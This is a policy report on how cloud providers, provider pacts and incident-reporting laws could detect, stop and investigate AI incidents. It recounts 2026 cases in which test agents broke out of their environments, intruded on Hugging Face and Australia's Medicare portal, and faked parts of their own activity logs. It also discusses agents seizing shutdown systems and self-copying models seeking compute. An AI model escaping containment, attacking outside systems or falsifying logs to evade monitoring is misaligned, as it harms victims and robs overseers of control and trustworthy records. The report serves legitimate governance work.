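A facility's electricity meter can show that a site is large, but finding out what the chips are doing requires a probe on the hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. That claim concerns the consumption of whole facilities, so it is compatible with the results in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. There, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second and used only that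 data to separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The operator cannot fake this reading through software, although somebody still has to fit the probe.

These advances help much more with detecting secret training than with detecting a dangerous agent. The 2026 tests sorted work into training, inference and other computing. An agent that books a hotel room and one that attacks the hotel's booking system would both be classed as inference.

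#### What customers could tell the provider

A provider could learn more from the same measurements if customers told it what to expect. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare the purpose of large jobs and that providers check the declarations against usage. Developers could do the same for risky tests. If a developer declared that certain machines should have no contact with the internet, the provider could treat any traffic leaving them as a warning sign, without reading the contents. This check might have revealed the open connections in the 2026 tests that Irregular supported, if those tests ran on rented machines. It would work less well against agents that get out through a server that fetches software from the internet, because the provider would expect some traffic from that server.

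Confidential computing might eventually allow more detailed checks. A protected part of the chip signs a record of selected facts about a job and keeps everything else secret. A developer could use this to prove to its provider, without handing over the model, that it had run a required safety test. Some data-centre chips already have the necessary hardware, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

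### A training run and a swarm of agents

Two calculations show how much harder it is to notice agents than training. The training run uses 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. No developer was known to have trained a model that large by early 2024. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so in that time one chip performs:

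10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, and their higher figure implies a slower chip. A provider would notice a run of either size, because its own managers would have to plan for setting aside and connecting tens of thousands of chips for one customer.

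The table assumes that 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in OpenAI's July tests, work for three days and that ten of them can share a server with eight chips. They would need 120 servers, or 960 chips, which is about 3% of the number in the training run. The power figures use the peak of 8.4 kilowatts that researchers measured on an H100 server during training, so they are only a rough guide for the agents.

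| | Training run | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 | 960 |
| Servers with eight chips | 4,000 | 120 |
| Peak power of the servers | 34 megawatts | 1 megawatt |
| Duration | 90 days | Three days |
| Chip-hours on the bill | 69 million | 69,000 |

The agents use about a thousandth as many chip-hours as the training run. The result depends on a guess that ten agents can share a server. If each agent needed its own server, they would occupy 9,600 chips, about 30% as many as the training run uses, and the provider might well ask what they were for. If a hundred could share a server, they would need 96 chips.

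Lowering the reporting level would not solve the problem. At 10²⁵ operations, the level the European Union uses for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, the training run would still need about 3,200 chips, more than three times the agents' 960. A limit low enough to catch the agents would also catch a great many harmless customers. A frontier developer would exceed it every day by serving its users, so the alarm would provide no information about the customers that matter most.

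### Which incidents a provider could notice

A cloud provider is therefore best placed to notice events that change the scale or ownership of computing. The clearest case is an undeclared training run, and another is an AI system that tries to obtain more machines for itself. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself, and they want providers to verify that customers are legitimate legal entities. Agents that started on one server and doubled the number every day would occupy 128 servers after a week, which would look strange in an account that had been steady for months. If they spread over many small accounts in different names, the provider would have to rely on its identity checks.

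In most of the 2026 incidents, by contrast, agents ran where their developers had put them, under accounts belonging to well-known customers, and did harm through unlabelled connections. A provider monitoring only chips, bills and power would probably have missed both the intrusion into Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare portal. It might have noticed the traffic if the developer had declared the machines isolated, but otherwise it would have had no reason to look.

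A cloud provider can help much more once a victim complains. A company under attack can usually see the attack's network address. If the address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can look up which customer was using it at that minute and warn that customer, even if it does not tell the victim who the customer is. Such an enquiry could have shortened the days in July when Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it. The attacker is harder to trace when agents work through somebody else's account or server, because the first search leads to another victim. Each provider along the way must then have kept its logs and be willing to check them.

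### Three ways to stop a workload

A cloud provider can stop an incident that it could not have detected itself, because it can act on information from law enforcement or another outside source. This is partly why Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification. A provider has three main ways to stop an incident, and each harms people who have nothing to do with it.

The most familiar way for a cloud provider to stop a customer's jobs is to suspend the customer's account. The provider's management software cancels the customer's access and ends the jobs running under the account. Providers already have full control over accounts and suspend them widely. The damage depends on what else the account contains. If a developer runs its experiments and its public service under one account, suspension would cut off every business that relies on the service. It could also lock out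 the developer's own staff just when they need to investigate.

Cutting network access leaves the machines running but prevents them from reaching anything outside. It protects victims at once, keeps the evidence in place and is easy to reverse. It also works when the customer has rented a bare machine and installed all the software itself, because the provider still controls the network. But users would lose any service running on those machines until the connection was restored. Agents could also keep doing damage inside the isolated group of machines, for example by deleting logs or taking over more of the developer's servers.

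Powering down the machines is the surest way to stop what is running on them, because it works even if the software no longer responds, but it also does the most damage. A training run loses all progress since it last saved its state, and investigators lose anything held only in the machines' memory, perhaps including the agents' latest steps. Other customers on the same machines or power circuit would also lose service. For most incidents, it would be sensible to cut the network first and power down the machines only if agents are still causing harm inside the provider's systems.

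None of these measures affects a copy of the model running elsewhere. They are also imprecise. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not yet stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so it has to stop an account or a set of machines and everything on them. Developers could reduce the damage by keeping each dangerous test in a separate account on separate machines and telling the provider which accounts those are. The provider could then end a test without interrupting products other people depend on.

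#### When the developer's own shutdown fails

A cloud provider's ability to stop a run matters when the developer's own shutdown systems fail. On 20 September 2026, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Where staff can still step in, a stop by the cloud provider would mainly save time. It would matter more if agents had taken control of the systems that staff use to shut them down.

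The benefit depends on how independent the two stops are. Suppose the developer's shutdown and the provider's each fail one time in ten when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both fail only one time in a hundred. If one cause can disable both, such as a stolen administrator password that works on both systems, the risk of both failing may stay close to one in ten. The provider's stop should therefore rely on separate staff, logins and control networks from the developer's. The provider also needs its own way to receive an alarm. If it acts only when the developer calls, it cannot help when the developer has misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's responders did several times before the July attack.

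Attackers could also misuse an outside stop. Someone impersonating a developer's head of security could persuade a provider to shut down a service that millions of people use. Checking the request with a known contact takes a few minutes and would prevent most such tricks. Requiring several approvals would be safer but slower. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* discusses a speculative design for risky training runs in which several parties share control of a digital "start switch", much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. For an emergency stop, however, one party should be able to cut the network immediately, because a short interruption is usually less harmful than an attack that continues. Restarting should need the agreement of several parties.

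On 18 September California's governor signed an order to advance the creation of a "kill switch" for rogue frontier models, Fladgate reports. A switch that exists only in the developer's software will share the weaknesses of developers' existing shutdown systems. Mengesha proposes that cloud providers file if-then plans alongside developers. A provider's plan could settle before an emergency which alarms lead to a network cut and which to a loss of power, who may request either, and which machines must stay on.

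## Whether cloud providers could and would act first

A cloud provider can cut off only the customers it hosts, so a pact among providers would cover the frontier only if most frontier models run on its members' machines. The largest providers have also invested heavily in the developers they might have to cut off.

### Who runs whose models

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta presumably use mostly their own companies' machines, and xAI runs its own data centres. The table shows what a pact among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could reach.

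| Developer | Main source of computing power | What the pact could reach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Most of it, but not what CoreWeave supplies |
| Anthropic | Google and Amazon | Most of it |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Nearly all of it, but Google would be policing itself |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus some rented machines | Only what it rents from members |
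| xAI | Its own data centres | Little or nothing |

The pact would reach three of these five developers but would provide an outside check on only OpenAI and Anthropic. A single provider could do much less. If Amazon alone cut off Anthropic, Anthropic's models would keep running on Google's machines.

The pact looks larger when measured by hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owns the most, roughly 25% according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so Meta's share must be smaller. It is probably above 5%, because each of the top American owners has more than all Chinese companies combined, which own just over 5%. The other four would therefore hold between 46% and 66%. Much of that serves ordinary customers, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers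 together use less than half of the world total.

Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion in OpenAI by June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), and it has also invested in Anthropic. Amazon has paid $50 billion for roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

Estimates of Amazon's stake in Anthropic depend on how one counts the loans that Amazon can convert into shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives about 9%. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* gives 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google after Anthropic's IPO. The shares that both companies receive for their loans give them a reason to protect Anthropic's value but, because the shares carry no votes, no say in how it handles an incident.

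### Who switched off Fable 5

Cloud platforms cut off a frontier model in June 2026, when the US government placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The times below are US Eastern and come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
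|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon | Told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards; at least five other companies also called by Friday morning |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | US government | Gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | US government | Ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own staff |
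| Evening | Anthropic | Decided to cut off everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time |
| Evening | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business | Revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request |
| By about 10 p.m. | | Users had lost Fable 5 |

The government gave the order, Anthropic chose a total shutdown, and AWS carried out part of it. According to the AWS status notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked for the change. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same statement.

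Anthropic probably needed AWS's help because AWS offered Fable 5 partly through Bedrock, a service it runs on its own infrastructure. AWS also offered the model through a platform that Anthropic operates, but the notice listed Bedrock as the affected service (AWS, 2026). *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot lost the model too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending traffic to the suspended models. A developer that wants to withdraw a model quickly needs a current list of every service that offers it, with a contact at each.

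The cut-off took less than five hours from the written order, which is fast for a worldwide product. But it stopped customers from using a model, and nothing public suggests that any provider disconnected the machines Anthropic used for research or training. Disconnecting those machines would be the relevant step if an agent escaped from an internal test.

Amazon's part is harder to interpret. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns (*Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*). Amazon evidently did so despite its large investment in Anthropic. Yet there is no public sign that AWS stopped selling Fable 5 on its own authority, even after Amazon had described the problem to officials.

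The warning may have been exaggerated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report. David Sacks blamed Amodei for refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Whoever was right, there needs to be a way to check a provider's evidence before it can set off a shutdown, particularly when the provider sells competing models.

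### Why providers might go first, and what holds them back

Cloud providers would not need to build an institution before they could act, because they are few, employ security staff around the clock, and already have contracts that let them suspend customers. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, allows immediate suspension if a customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. But none of these advantages gives a provider a reason to cut off a major customer.

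#### Conflicts of interest

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $66 million a day. It could afford to lose a day of that, but the whole relationship is worth far more. One estimate is that OpenAI may account for 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Amazon's profits rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Its net profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its investment in Anthropic.

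These providers also compete with their customers. In its flotation filing, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reports. A provider might therefore wait too long to suspend a company it partly owns, or act too readily against a rival. A pact among several providers would not remove the problem, because Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

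#### Liability for a wrongful shutdown

Even with the right to suspend a customer, a provider may have to pay if the alarm was false. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting off a customer over a false alarm would cost the provider $50 million in damages and lost business, while failing to stop a real attack would cost it only $10 million because the victims bear most of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, the provider gains from cutting the connection only when 10*p* exceeds 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 83%.

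If the attack would cost $200 million in total, cutting the connection is worthwhile for society once *p* exceeds 50/250, or 20%. Between 20% and 83%, a self-interested provider waits when it should act. A safe harbour that reduced the provider's own loss to $5 million would lower its threshold to 33%. The customer would then bear most of the cost of a false alarm, so the law or the contract should also provide some compensation.

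#### Customers who can leave

Large developers cannot easily move to a more lenient provider in the short term. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has promised to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and it owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle. Anthropic also made 48% of its revenue through the three companies' platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

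Future contracts give developers more bargaining power. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other suppliers a further $125–150 billion for computing capacity between 2028 and 2031. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI are also reportedly interested in investing in their own machines. A provider that was strict on its own could lose the next order, so a shared rule would be safer for all providers. But if the rule is too harsh, it will encourage developers to build their own data centres, where no outside provider can intervene.

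#### Confidentiality

A provider that tells its competitors about a customer's incident may reveal how much computing power the customer uses and for what. Anthropic complains in its filing that the cloud companies can already see its pricing and commercial terms. American law is less of an obstacle than the contracts. The Stored Communications Act generally allows a provider to give another company records about a customer, but not the contents of communications. It restricts giving the same records to the government, with exceptions that include life-threatening emergencies.

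Providers could avoid most of the problem by sharing very little. One provider needs to send another only the attacking address and a time. The recipient can then confirm that it has warned its customer without saying who the customer is.

#### Models that need no provider

A pact among cloud providers could not stop someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Its members could still refuse that person extra computing capacity and help trace attacks that pass through their networks. The pact's limited reach is a reason not to rely on providers alone, but it does not weaken the case for covering OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused several of the known incidents of 2026.

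### What the law asks of providers

American lawmakers have focused on who rents cloud computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing, like the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

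The proposal rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required the reports on AI training. The order behind the identity checks, which he signed in 2021, remained in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Even a final rule would have done little about the 2026 incidents, because the developers were well-known American companies. It would be more useful against an escaped system that tried to rent machines under a false foreign identity.

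Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can often use the same chips by renting them in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control who may use the chips remotely. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which the Senate did not take up, and another in January 2026. The bill does not appear to have become law. It would not require a cloud provider to respond when an approved customer's agent attacks somebody.

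California came closest to a duty that would apply during an incident. Its bill SB 1047 covered operators of very large computing clusters, those capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations each. When a customer wanted enough power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- verify the customer's identity and business purpose
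- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records of the network addresses the customer used
- be able to shut down promptly all resources the customer was using to train or run models

The last duty would have required an outside means of shutdown, like the one OpenAI lacked when its automatic shutdown failed in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. The law that California adopted a year later places its safety duties on developers and omits the bill's duties on cluster operators.

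Providers can suspend customers under their contracts, and a government can sometimes compel a shutdown through export controls. The United States does not seem to have a general law that requires cloud providers to help contain an AI incident or protects them if they do so in good faith.

### How domain registries contained Conficker

Companies that run internet infrastructure have acted together without a law before. Conficker, a computer worm, was a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and it infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. To receive instructions, each infected computer used the date to generate 250 domain names each day and tried to contact them. The worm's creators had to register only one of those names in time to take control.

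Security researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate each day's names in advance. One of them, Rick Wesson, began by buying names with his own money. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It brought together security companies, researchers, ICANN (which coordinates the domain name system) and the registries that manage endings such as .com and .org. The registries blocked the names or let researchers direct them to servers the researchers controlled, which also revealed where many of the infected machines were.

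The worm's authors responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings. Each machine tried 500 of them, so any one name had a 1% chance of being on a given machine's list. If the group missed a single name that the authors had registered, about 50,000 of the five million infected machines would find it. The group had only weeks to recruit registries around the world. Most of these registries managed national endings, and ICANN had little power to compel them, but enough cooperated to block most of the names.

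This was possible because researchers could give the registries an exact list of names, and a known date made the request urgent. Hardly any of the names belonged to legitimate customers, so the registries lost almost nothing by blocking them. No registry lost an important client or helped a competitor by taking part.

The group did much less to remove the worm. In April the worm's creators bypassed the domain names by sending an update directly between infected machines, and used it to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. Blocking domain names also did not clean any computers, and millions were still infected more than a year later. *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned*, a 2010 review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, named not cleaning up those machines as the group's biggest failure. Volunteers had done much of the work, with little help from governments.

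Refusing to rent new machines to an escaped model is the closest equivalent cloud providers have to blocking an unused domain name, and no legitimate customer loses service. Cutting off a developer's existing machines is a much harder decision, and Conficker offers little evidence that competing providers would make it together. The worm's direct updates also show that a system denied one route may find another, so providers should keep tracing an escaped model after blocking it.

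### What a provider pact would need

The smallest useful pact would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with Oracle and CoreWeave joining soon afterwards to cover OpenAI. It would need at least these terms:

- Tracing: every member staffs a desk day and night, looks up an attacking address within an hour, warns the customer and preserves the logs.
- A narrow trigger: a member cuts the network only when a victim's evidence matches its own traffic records and the developer has not stopped the attack within, say, 30 minutes.
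- Advance consent: developers accept the same emergency clause in every member's contract, so that moving to another member gains them nothing. Members would need antitrust advice before agreeing on this clause.
- An independent review: someone who neither competes with the developer nor owns part of it decides within a day whether the cut should continue.
- Protection from damages: a provider that follows the procedure in good faith does not pay for an honest mistake, and the customer has some route to compensation.

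Cloud providers could start tracing attacks and denying escaped AI systems access to their machines without new legislation. They would probably not accept the emergency clause until they had legal protection, and developers would be unwise to accept it without the independent review.

The five tests give an uneven result:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge | Weak | Providers seldom notice a misbehaving agent before a victim or developer tells them |
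| Coverage | Good for OpenAI and Anthropic, weak elsewhere | Meta and xAI mostly use their own machines, and Google would be judging itself |
| Power to act | Strong | Members can cut connections and stop machines, although they may also interrupt unrelated services |
| Reason to act when it is costly | Weak | Customers, investments and the risk of damages all favour waiting |
| Openness to later members | Fairly good | Other providers can add a tracing desk cheaply, but small ones may struggle with emergency duties |

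Providers are therefore more likely to start a tracing service than a shutdown pact. Their power to stop a system would become useful in an emergency if developers or victims warned them early and a government gave them stronger reasons to act. A government could protect providers from lawsuits when they cut off service in good faith, or make them liable when they ignore a confirmed attack from their own machines.

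## Reporting laws and agreements between friendly regulators

A government can order a company to report an incident and fine it for failing to do so, which neither a voluntary consortium nor a cloud provider can do. But most of its powers end at its border, while an AI agent can reach a server in any country. Two governments could partly overcome this limit through a bilateral arrangement, which is an agreement between them or their regulators, whether legally binding or not. It would be easiest to start with friendly governments because they already trust each other with secrets.

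### What two regulators can agree to do

The simplest arrangement is for two regulators to exchange reports. A developer tells one regulator about an incident, and that regulator forwards the report to the other if people or systems in the other's country are at risk. In a joint investigation, staff from both countries examine the same logs and question the same employees, so the victim's government does not have to rely on the company's account. Regulators can also recognise each other's rules, so that a report filed under one country's law satisfies the other's. Developers would probably like recognition best, since they would not have to write several versions of one report during an emergency.

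All of these depend on a domestic duty to report incidents. Suppose that the United States and Australia had agreed before August 2026 to forward every incident report within a day. When OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, no federal law specifically required it to tell the US government, so American officials might have had nothing to forward. A joint investigation cannot begin until one government knows about the incident, and it will depend on the company's goodwill unless one of the governments can demand evidence. Recognition requires both governments to have rules that can be compared. An agreement without reporting duties could still provide a list of contacts, so OpenAI would not have had to guess whom to call.

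### The duties compared

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident
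- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same list, but an earlier version of the bill had a broader one. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the earlier bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which its sponsor's office said could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought the definitions into line with California's. The two states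 now have compatible terms because New York adopted the narrower definition. Two countries that wanted to recognise each other's rules could easily settle on the narrower definition too.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act's duty still applies to it.

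Australia has no such law yet, but on 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline in days or give a starting date.

| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Whether the report may go abroad |
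|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The law names only state bodies and the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Perhaps: the office may send it to "other governmental entities", a term the act leaves undefined |
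| EU, AI Act and Code | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days under the Code | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, to regulators in countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| Australia, planned | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The Australian government | Not yet settled |

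The New York entries come from the amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite Article 78(5) of the AI Act as the basis for the EU's power to send reports abroad. They think the United States should use this provision because the European AI Office will soon hold information that could protect Americans.

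On paper, the European AI Office and New York's new office could exchange reports sooner than most pairs. New York's office belongs to a financial regulator that already deals with foreign supervisors, and the wording of New York's law could be read to allow sharing reports with a foreign recipient. However, the AI Office would send most of the reports, because New York's definition of a reportable incident covers far fewer events.

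#### What a deadline would have changed

The Medicare case shows how much the choice of deadline matters. OpenAI notified Australia 10 to 40 days after discovering the access. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days, while a 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by at most 25 days and might have made no difference.

Neither deadline would have shortened the six weeks or more between the access and its discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. A reporting law therefore also needs a duty to monitor. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by putting off a formal conclusion, because the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief.

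### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, explain how an attack by hundreds of agents could fall outside the law. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and nobody was killed or injured. The fourth kind, deception, has several conditions. The agents had to deceive OpenAI, but they might instead have been using every available means to finish the task. The test also must not have been designed to produce the deception, which was probably true because ExploitGym measures hacking skill and nobody meant the agents to attack a real company. Finally,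 the deception had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion that did little damage is very different from one that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

The first condition looks easier to meet now than when Snow spoke. METR's inquiry, published 16 days later, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is close to the ordinary meaning of deceiving a developer's monitoring. California could reasonably reconsider its position, but it could still reach the same answer because of the condition about catastrophic risk.

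A deeper problem is that officials need a report to judge whether an incident reveals a serious danger, yet under this definition the developer has to establish the danger before it must report. Even then, the report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. An investigator could not learn from these facts how the agents escaped.

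California also can't easily tell whether developers are complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stronger rules, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, made much the same complaint at the August hearing.

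OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the server takeover of early July, which took place inside OpenAI's own systems and was the best opportunity for a warning.

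OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules did not then require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share its lessons routinely with other developers. The notification therefore did not ensure that anyone else learned from the failure.

### The missing federal duty

A foreign government looking for an American partner would naturally turn to the federal government, but would find little there to coordinate with. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord sets no deadline and does not require companies to notify regulators.

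The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, is preparing a way for companies to report breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government. It is not a regulator, so someone with legal authority would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. Until then, a company that ignores the government's October demand for immediate disclosure may face political pressure but would not be breaking a federal reporting law.

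A federal law would help foreign partners by giving them a single American counterpart, but it could also leave them worse off. The FRONTIER Act would override the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that this override isn't tied to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive, and developers would then owe reports to nobody in the United States. A sentence in the bill making the override depend on the duties could prevent this.

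California and New York have a safer solution in their laws, which let a developer comply by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has approved that rule. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Two countries could use almost the same clause to recognise each other's rules.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

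GovAI's policy brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes to both the American state laws and the EU's rules. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong in 2026:

- Require reports of near misses. This would have covered the July server takeover.
- Cover training, testing and internal use. Most of the year's known escapes happened before the models reached customers.
- Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. METR could examine OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it, and on terms OpenAI had agreed.
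- Make it possible to trace an agent to its owner. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve. Without the message board and transcripts, METR could not have corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives.
- Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
- Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons across the industry.

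Near misses are the most disputed type of incident. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would do the same, requiring reports only for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similarly serious events.

The volume of reports would be a difficulty, but probably a manageable one. If developers reported 30,000 cases a year in which agents exceeded their limits, and an official spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. It would be harder to recognise the few cases that matter, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do with far more information. Arnold and Llerena suggest a sensible compromise in which short reports would cover a wide range of events and only the most serious would need a detailed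 one. Companies could also send some reports at regular intervals, with cases grouped and names removed.

The recommendations on tracing agents and preserving data may matter most for two governments working together, because an investigator in Canberra can do little with an incident report if a developer in California has already deleted the logs.

### Safe harbours and the pilots' reporting system

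The best-known safe harbour for near misses began after a TWA airliner approaching Washington in December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting hazards. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA had the technical knowledge to analyse them and no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in this way:

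1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, and send an alert if they see an urgent hazard.
3. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who keeps it as proof of filing.
4. The report goes into a public database without names.
5. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, the reporter can use the proof to avoid a fine or suspension.

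The protection applies only if the reporter files within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the reporter has not been found in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

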